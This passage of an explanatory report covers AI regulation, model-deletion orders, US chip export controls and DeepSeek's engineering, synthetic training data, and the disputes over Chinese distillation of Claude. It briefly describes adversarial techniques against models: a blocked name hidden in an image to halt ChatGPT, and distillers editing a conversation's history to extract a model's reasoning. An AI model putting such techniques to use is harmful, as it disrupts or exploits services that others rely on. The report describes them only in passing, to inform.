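Privacy law therefore delayed Meta's use of these posts by about a year and gave users a way to opt out. Meta could still train on the posts of users who did not opt out.

### American orders to delete models

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. European regulators usually do not go this far.

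The clearest example is the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app Ever grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. The company used faces from those pictures to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

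Everalbum also offers an unusually clear comparison between places with and without a privacy law. From May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, the company let users choose whether to turn on face recognition if they were in the EU or in Illinois, Texas or Washington, three states with laws on biometric data. For everyone else, it was on by default and could not be turned off until April 2019. Because the app and the company were the same, the laws are by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

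In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to similar deletions in 2023, after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

These were specialised systems, much cheaper to replace than the model behind a leading chatbot. Having to delete a leading chatbot's model would be a far heavier penalty than most fines. Even a small risk of a deletion order gives a developer reason to record where personal data came from and to keep doubtful data out of the main training run. According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion, EU regulators can also order a model's deletion if less drastic measures are not enough.

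### ChatGPT's blocked names

In November 2024 ChatGPT users noticed that it would not write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. When one of them came up, ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the conversation. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which shows that the block was a filter on the consumer product and not a change to the model's weights.

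The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue for defamation, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first found his name blocked later that year.

The reasons for the other blocks are mostly inferred. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. He had written about it but said he had never sued OpenAI or heard from it. Scorza sat on the board of the Garante, the authority behind ChatGPT's suspension in Italy, so a privacy request is a plausible cause of his block. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names, but it told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block.

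A complaint noyb filed in April 2024 helps explain why OpenAI would use such a blunt method. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct just the date. Blocking a name takes little time or money, and it prevents false statements about that person regardless of what the model has learned.

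Blocking a name also affects people who never complained, such as a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. People can abuse the block, too. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint print in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. A website could similarly include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

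The EU may soon let companies comply with privacy law by filtering a model's outputs when deleting personal data isn't feasible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training and running AI systems.

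National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first resisted the article on AI training. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft from April 2026 that rejected it. The article was back by October 21, when the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments still kept the existing definition of personal data.

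KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains the Council's version, now numbered Article 88bis. A company could use personal data to develop or run an AI system without consent if it had a legitimate interest, and people could object. A company could not deliberately collect sensitive data, such as health records, for training, and would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

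noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over people's rights. KIberblick reads the text as keeping the requirement to weigh those rights in each case. Meta and others already rely on legitimate interest, so for them the article would mostly make an existing practice safer. How much further it went would depend on how strictly regulators and courts did the weighing.

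None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it would negotiate with the Council. If the clause on sensitive data survives, it could weaken one of the main legal reasons to research unlearning. A developer that could show that deletion is impossible would need only a reliable filter, which costs much less than changing the model.

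## Did chip export controls cause the efficient designs of Chinese models?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained for a reported $5.6 million. US chip controls explain some of V3's engineering, mainly how DeepSeek divided the work among chips with slow connections. They explain much less of its best-known savings, which developers with unrestricted access to chips were also pursuing. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that the controls had forced DeepSeek to become efficient.

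### The rules and the chips made to fit them

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two thresholds at once, one for computing power and one for the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, could therefore keep selling to China by slowing only the connections. It did so with the A800 in late 2022 and again in 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100, its best chip at the time.

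| Date | What the US changed | Effect on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on computing power combined with connection speed | Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Drops the connection test and limits computing power alone | H800 sales end; Nvidia makes the H20, with fast connections but about a seventh of the H100's computing power |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers lose a key component |
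| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, then relents that summer | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the H200, an improved H100, case by case | Some stronger chips become legal to sell |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of US chips in other countries | Renting chips abroad becomes harder |

The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, 2026). It also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop companies in countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips in data centres they don't own (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions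 on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences. The US still bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

### What the H800 lost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia had made the H800 as a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips in the same server, 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The H800 has the same memory as the H100 and does the kind of arithmetic AI uses at the same speed.

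A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share it must constantly exchange results. Each of DeepSeek's servers held eight H800 chips. In practice, each chip could send about 160 GB/s to chips in its own server and about 40 GB/s to chips in other servers.

The H800's slower connections most clearly affected how DeepSeek split the model across chips. Developers often use tensor parallelism, which divides a single calculation among several chips and combines their partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this during training because the H800's connections made it inefficient. They put different layers and different experts on different chips instead.

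### Node-limited routing

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, a router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, and another expert handles every token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over eight servers, or nodes, with 32 experts on each. If the chosen experts were on eight different servers, the token's data would have to cross the slow links between servers eight times.

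DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. The system sends only one copy to each server, which passes it on to the right chips over the faster internal links. The router also has to choose experts from at most four servers, a restriction called node-limited routing. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the selection:

- The router scores how well each expert suits the token.
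- For each server, it adds up the two highest scores.
- It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
- It picks the eight best experts on those four servers.

Each copy of a token's data is about 7,000 bytes, which takes roughly 0.18 microseconds to send at 40 GB/s.

| Method | Copies over the slow links | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for each expert | 8 | 1.4 microseconds |
| One copy for each server, any experts | 5.3 on average | 0.9 microseconds |
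| One copy for each server, at most four servers | 4 at most | 0.7 microseconds |

The average of 5.3 assumes that the router chooses experts at random. Forwarding eight copies within the servers takes another 0.36 microseconds at 160 GB/s, but the system does this while other data is crossing the slow links, so it adds little delay. The drawback is that the router sometimes has to skip an expert it would otherwise have picked.

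The H800 only partly explains node-limited routing, which Zhao and colleagues present as a response to that chip. The method reduces traffic between servers, whereas the export rules had slowed the connections inside them. Nvidia's standard H100 server had the same eight network cards at the same speed, so an American developer would have had the same bottleneck. The H800 probably influenced the choice of four servers as the limit more than the decision to set a limit.

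### DualPipe

Even with node-limited routing, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek addressed this with a training schedule called DualPipe.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips, and batches of text move through the stages in order. Each batch goes forward through the model to produce predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the weights. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence, so a chip usually has a forward step for one batch and a backward step for another. While it computes one, it exchanges data for the other. If computation and communication each take 10 milliseconds, doing them in turn takes 20, while overlapping them takes little more than 10.

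The schedule requires two copies of the model's parameters. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, which left 112 for the training computation.

Slow connections made DualPipe more valuable, and DeepSeek depended more on a good pipeline because it had ruled out tensor parallelism. But much of the communication that DualPipe hides is between servers, where H100 users had the same problem. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the schedule also saves time when there is little communication to hide.

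### Latent attention and 8-bit training

When a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. This record, called the key-value cache, can fill a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's entry into a short list of numbers, which the model learns to use during training. The cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek's V3, compared with 516 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

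The export rules do not explain latent attention well. The H800 had as much memory as the H100, and latent attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run, which helps any company with many users. DeepSeek had already introduced it with V2 in May 2024.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But rounding can erase small values. If 1,000 and 0.001 share one scale, the smaller number becomes zero, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise storage at regular intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

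Both the H100 and the H800 could do 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's software already supported it. A company with few chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one, but so does a company that pays for them by the hour. The slow links were also a smaller reason to use 8-bit numbers, which halve the traffic when the system sends tokens to experts.

| Design choice | What it saves | Does the H800's limit explain it? |
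|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside servers | Yes |
| DualPipe | Time lost to communication | Partly |
| Node-limited routing | Traffic between servers | Partly |
| 8-bit training | Computing, memory and some traffic | Only slightly |
| Latent attention | Memory when running the model | No |
| Mixture of experts | Computing for each token | No |

DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.576 million for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, and is not what the company paid for its chips.

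### DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, which can take in a million tokens at once. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with a million tokens of input this version needs 27 percent of the computing per new token and 10 percent of the cache memory that the previous model, V3.2, needed.

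Most of the saving comes from storing one cache entry for several tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens into each entry and read only the most relevant entries. Others merge much longer stretches of text into each entry and read all the entries.

V4 no longer restricts tokens to four servers, because DeepSeek reorganised how it spreads the work. Each chip now handles its experts in small groups, computing on one group's data while the next group's is still arriving. This made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it would be with methods that keep data transfer and computation separate.

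DeepSeek also calculated how much connection speed such a system needs. For V4's larger version, each GB/s is enough to hide communication behind computation running at about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need about 163 GB/s, and a faster connection would help little. DeepSeek advised chipmakers to aim for this ratio.

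In September 2026 DeepSeek released another model, which needs 890 bytes of cache per token in the chip's fast memory, about a quarter of what the smaller V4 model needs. A million tokens take up about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 70 at V3's rate. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the aim was to make AI agents cheaper to run, because they read long documents and quickly fill memory. US limits on selling high-bandwidth memory to China may make such savings more valuable there, but American companies that run agents have the same memory problem.

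V4 also runs on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tested the wave system on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to V4 by the day of its release, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis also note that Huawei documented support for running V4 from the first day. Export controls are a likely reason for this cooperation, since a new rule could cut off a Chinese company that depends on Nvidia's chips. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and these reports don't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips.

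### What others allege about DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek has described V3's training hardware in detail. It later reported that it trained R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, on 512 H800s.

Others say DeepSeek had better chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. That June a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US did not allow it to buy.

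The *Financial Times*, also citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training.

DeepSeek's account is credible for V3, because many details of the design match the H800's particular weaknesses. But if the company had access to other chips for research, it was less short of computing power than its cluster of 2,048 H800s suggests. If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwell chips, scarcity would be a weaker explanation for that model's design.

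### Would DeepSeek have become efficient anyway?

DeepSeek's engineers were saving money on the connections between chips before the first chip export controls. In 2021 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It chose a cheaper version with slower connections, though it could legally have bought the faster one, and wrote its own software to compensate. Its engineers later reported that the cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's standard system at half the cost.

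Developers outside China, who faced no chip ban, adopted similar methods. Google published a 600-billion-parameter mixture of experts in 2020, and the American companies xAI and Databricks released mixture-of-experts models in March 2024. In June 2024 Character.AI, an American chatbot company, reported that it trained its models with 8-bit numbers and had cut the size of their cache by a factor of more than 20. V3 was therefore not the first model to use either kind of saving, but it combined them at an unusually large scale, and DeepSeek published the details.

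Costs were also falling everywhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with an existing trend of costs falling about fourfold a year for a given level of performance. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, so the argument is self-interested, but it is still a reasonable objection to attributing all of V3's savings to US policy.

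DeepSeek describes the chip shortage mainly as an obstacle. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited V3's cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although its network could have connected more than 16,000. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower general knowledge to its being trained with less computing power than leading rival models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models.

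Faster hardware would also have made some of this engineering less necessary. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, in an ideal case, the connections between their servers would limit V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user. A newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 GB/s would raise the limit to about 1,200.

This mixed evidence fits Acemoglu's theory of scarcity, since a shortage of chips can slow a company's overall progress even while its engineers find ways to use chips more efficiently. The controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency and shaped how it connected its chips. Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably still have built an efficient mixture-of-experts model and trained it on more chips.

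### What earlier controls did to Chinese innovation

One company's history cannot show what it would have done without the controls. Two studies of earlier US restrictions compared many Chinese firms and reached opposite results.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods that could help China's military. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Commerce Department removed 18 from the final version, so the team could compare firms that had imported controlled products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

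Relative to the second group, firms that lost access increased their research and development spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. They also bought 55.4 percent less of the controlled goods from all countries combined, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

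The Commerce Department chose the 18 products after considering their military use, how much of each the US exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Importers of these products may therefore have been closer to defence work, and rising Chinese government spending on that work, rather than the controls, could explain why they innovated more. But the increase in innovation came mainly from firms that the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely.

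A World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse for firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. It compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not. After a firm was added to the list, its patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, while firms without such partners became more likely to file patents.

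These results can both be right. The 2007 rule mainly cut firms off from goods, while being on the Entity List also tended to end their research partnerships. DeepSeek's situation was closer to that of firms under the 2007 rule. It was not on the Entity List when it trained V3, and a 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

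However, neither study covers the 2022 chip rules. China could find or develop substitutes for many of the goods restricted in 2007, but advanced AI chips are exceptionally hard to make, and the US also restricts the equipment for making them. Patent counts also don't show whether firms learned to use their existing chips more efficiently.

### Efficiency research and open release

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the October 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on efficient AI grew relative to the number of American ones. The topics included compressing models and running them on small devices.

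The comparison counts efficiency papers instead of measuring their share of all AI research, so it can't separate a change of focus from general growth. Suppose each country starts with 100 efficiency papers a quarter. If China's AI research doubles in every field and US research grows by 20 percent in every field, China will publish 80 more efficiency papers a quarter than the US, even though neither has changed its priorities.

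The same study links the controls to open-weight models. A company that worries about losing access to foreign technology has reason to prefer models it can run and modify itself. To test this, Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies developers make of a project so they can change it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the five weeks before and after four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they associated with China, compared with 0.012 among those they associated with the US. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

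This is weak evidence that the controls caused the change. The study infers a developer's country from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the US. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" group would include much of the working day in India and Europe. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and that release alone could have increased interest in such projects.

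The Chinese government also began supporting open technology before the chip controls. A 2015 strategy encouraged open innovation, and the government's 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities. Meta, which had no shortage of chips, published the weights of its Llama models partly so that outside developers would build on them. Liang gave a similar reason in the 2024 interview, saying that open release helped DeepSeek attract talent.

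Chip controls could still have given Chinese companies more reason to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can gain influence by letting them run the model on their own hardware. That motive would be strongest for companies such as DeepSeek, but neither the fork counts nor the companies' own statements show how much it mattered.

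## How far did legal pressure cause the turn to synthetic data?

Since 2023, model-written text has grown from a small supplement to a large part of the training data for many language models. Most developers who explain their use of synthetic data say that it gives better results, that human text is running short, or that people rarely write down the kind of text they need. Law could explain some of the growth, because model-written text needs no licence from an author and records of invented patients involve no real person who could ask for erasure. But law is the main motive only for artificial personal records and for a few datasets that their makers want to share.

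### Four kinds of synthetic data

| Kind | How a developer makes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Text written from scratch | Asks a model for a new text on a chosen topic | "A puddle shrinks on a sunny day because its water escapes into the air as vapour." |
| Rephrased real text | Gives a model an existing page to rewrite | The forum post "tyre kept going flat, valve was loose lol" becomes "A loose valve can let air out of a tyre that has no puncture." |
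| A stronger model's outputs | Collects a better model's answers and trains a weaker model on them | "From 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes, and 11:15 is 35 minutes later, so the journey takes 95 minutes." |
| Artificial records | Generates data in the form of personal records | "Female, 47, type 2 diabetes, metformin 500 mg twice daily", which describes no real patient |

These kinds of synthetic data overlap, since a stronger model can also write a textbook from scratch, but they raise different legal questions. Rephrasing starts from someone's existing text, the owner of a stronger model may set terms for the use of its outputs, and an artificial record may resemble a real person too closely.

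### From Phi to trillions of tokens

Microsoft's small Phi models made synthetic pretraining data well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced the first, phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, on the first attempt.

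Three months later Microsoft extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the team chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion more tokens to train phi-1.5. The only human-written training data was the 6 billion tokens of code and related text reused from phi-1.

Larger developers then adopted synthetic text, mostly alongside human text. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had used earlier models to write trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

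| Model | Date | Synthetic share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 14% (1 billion of 7 billion tokens) |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | About 78% (21 billion of 27 billion) |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | December 2024 | About 55%, including rewritten web pages |
| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | About 40%, if the mix holds each synthetic token once |

The table does not show a trend for the whole industry, because Microsoft built the Phi models partly to find out what synthetic data could do. The leading American companies don't publish comparable shares.

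Synthetic data took over sooner in the later stages of training. Nvidia reported in 2024 that models had generated more than 98 percent of the data it used to turn Nemotron-4 340B into an assistant. To train its late-2025 model V3.2 as an agent, DeepSeek generated about 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks.

### Better results at a lower cost

Phi's developers argued that a clear textbook teaches more per token than an average web page. Microsoft's Phi-4 report explained that a model learns more easily when each step of an argument follows from the last, which is often not the case in human writing. The report therefore rejected the idea that synthetic data is a cheap substitute for human text.

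Rephrasing can also help a model learn more from pages that a developer already has. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this in 2025. A model trained ten times on the same text answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9 percent correctly.

The rewriting doesn't need an expensive model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, for most instructions, using a generator with more than 1 billion parameters brought almost no further gain. Turning pages into teaching material worked better than paraphrasing them. Adding synthetic text raised the trained models' scores by about five points, but the original web pages remained essential for common sense and varied language.

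### A shortage of human text

Yu and Xiong say in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) that they turned to synthetic data because large models now need far more text than people have written. To simulate this shortage, they trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that a common rule recommends for their size. They used two generators to write new versions of that text, and kept adjusting the generators towards whatever the model had not yet learned. Training on the new versions was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the originals.

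Law contributes to this shortage when publishers opt out or sue. But respecting opt-outs removed only about 8 percent of the English tokens from the training data of Apertus, a Swiss model. The first Llama models were trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023, and Qwen3 was trained on about 26 times as many two years later. Growing demand therefore explains far more of the shortage than opt-outs do, although the text that publishers withhold is probably better than average.

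### Text that people never wrote

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and agents use software over many steps. Both need examples of intermediate work, such as failed attempts and corrections, which people seldom publish. *SYNTH* (2025), the French company Pleias's announcement of a fully synthetic dataset, gives this shortage as the reason leading developers have reconsidered their reliance on web archives. No change in copyright or privacy law would supply these examples, because there is nothing to license.

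### Projects that name law as a motive

Pleias also gives a legal reason for making SYNTH, its synthetic dataset. It had earlier built Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed and public domain text. SYNTH starts from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, whose licence allows reuse, and turns them into problems, worked solutions, conversations and stories. Pleias generated these only with models whose owners place no restrictions on their outputs. It argues that this combination "solves data releasability under most jurisdictions", so it can publish the dataset as well as train on it.

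Even for Pleias, a company that specialises in lawful data, law was one of several motives for turning to synthetic data. In a January 2026 presentation, *Open Data Flows PCL*, the company wrote of its work on open data that "Most people don't care (even regulators)", and linked the shift to synthetic data with the rise of reasoning models. Pleias trained two very small models on less than 200 billion tokens of the synthetic dataset SYNTH. The larger, with 321 million parameters, was the best of its size on the tests Pleias chose, but the company concedes that fully synthetic training will not yet produce anything like GPT-5.

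The legal motive is stronger in MixtureVitae, a dataset that Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built to minimise copyright risk. They started with public domain works, openly licensed text and government documents. Limiting human text to these sources for legal reasons left them with too few conversations and worked solutions, so they added synthetic ones.

The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on MixtureVitae and on rival datasets, using 300 billion tokens for each model. MixtureVitae beat the other permissively licensed datasets on average, came close to the best unlicensed ones, and did especially well in mathematics and programming. It only matched the Common Pile on everyday common sense, where both did worse than unlicensed web data. The synthetic additions thus improved the skills they targeted but did not make up for the missing blogs and hobby pages.

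Legal caution can also lead developers away from synthetic data. The Common Pile, for example, left out model-written text because the licence status of such text was unsettled.

The legal motive is clearest in medicine. In 2017 Jason Walonoski and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit, described Synthea, a program that simulates patients from birth. It uses public health statistics and clinical guidelines to determine when they fall ill and how doctors treat them. The team wanted health records free of the legal, privacy and intellectual property restrictions that made real records hard to share. Dow Jones Risk Journal's *Synthetic Data in AI Model Training* (2026) describes similar uses in finance, where companies simulate transactions to train fraud detectors. Apple also uses synthetic emails to protect privacy, but it cites no law.

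### Legal risks that remain

Synthetic text may have no author, but the model that wrote it probably learned from protected works. In late 2024, Pleias released models based on Common Corpus and said it had added more than 30 billion synthetic words. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) warned that if the models that generated those words had learned from unlicensed data, people could see this as "copyright laundering". But GENCI, the French agency that supplied the computing, describes Pleias's synthetic examples as fully compliant with European copyright law.

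The size of this risk depends on how courts resolve the disputes over training. If US courts keep treating training on lawfully acquired books as fair use, a developer who uses the resulting model's outputs faces less legal risk. The Munich court's view that a model can contain copies increases that risk. The model may also repeat a passage it has memorised, and a new model trained on its outputs could then memorise the same passage.

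Rephrasing is riskier than writing from scratch, because the developer has to copy the original page before rewriting it. A court ruled against ROSS even though it had adapted Westlaw's headnotes into questions, and a developer who rephrases a competitor's articles to build a competing product could face a similar claim.

A synthetic record still counts as personal data under the GDPR if someone can link it to an identifiable person, as Dow Jones Risk Journal points out. Synthea largely avoids this problem by simulating patients from statistics, but programs that learn from real records may reproduce unusual ones. In 2022 Theresa Stadler and colleagues found that such synthetic data either left some people exposed or lost much of its usefulness.

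### Terms that forbid training on outputs

OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. These companies rely heavily on contracts because copyright, which generally requires a human author, gives the outputs little protection. They don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

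The owners of open-weight models have become more permissive about training other models on their outputs. Meta dropped its ban in July 2024, on condition that the new model's name begin with "Llama". DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation when it released R1 in January 2025. Pleias notes that Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models now place no restrictions on outputs.

Such terms affect which models' outputs a careful developer trains on. Nguyen and colleagues accepted synthetic text only from permissively licensed models, which ruled out the strongest commercial ones. A team that follows everyone's terms may therefore train on outputs from Chinese open-weight models rather than from Claude or Gemini.

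### The disputes over Chinese distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China. In April, the White House made a broader accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies.

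The same month, Anthropic published figures for individual developers, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* collects them. The figures cover different periods, so daily averages make them easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
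| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter rules for its rivals. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics call Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because AI companies train on copyrighted work and defend this as fair use.

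Distilled text is probably a small part of any large model's training data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1 percent of Qwen3's pretraining data. But later training uses much less text, and a strong model's reasoning is especially valuable at that stage. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement".

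A breach of terms of service is hard to punish across borders. Lee explains in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) that whether distillation is unlawful depends on how the developer got access to the stronger model and on the contracts and statutes that governed that access. Uren describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) a grey market in which middlemen resell access to Claude in China at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some middlemen also sell logs of their customers' exchanges with Claude to model makers. A developer who only buys these logs may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

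The US government has so far avoided the harshest response. In June 2026 it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October it had blacklisted none of them over distillation.

Technical barriers have had more effect. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. One change stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited a person familiar with Z.AI's plans, who said that such safeguards had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

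Chip controls, by contrast, give Chinese developers more reason to distil, because learning from a finished model takes less research and computing than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs and presents them partly as a way round the chip shortage.

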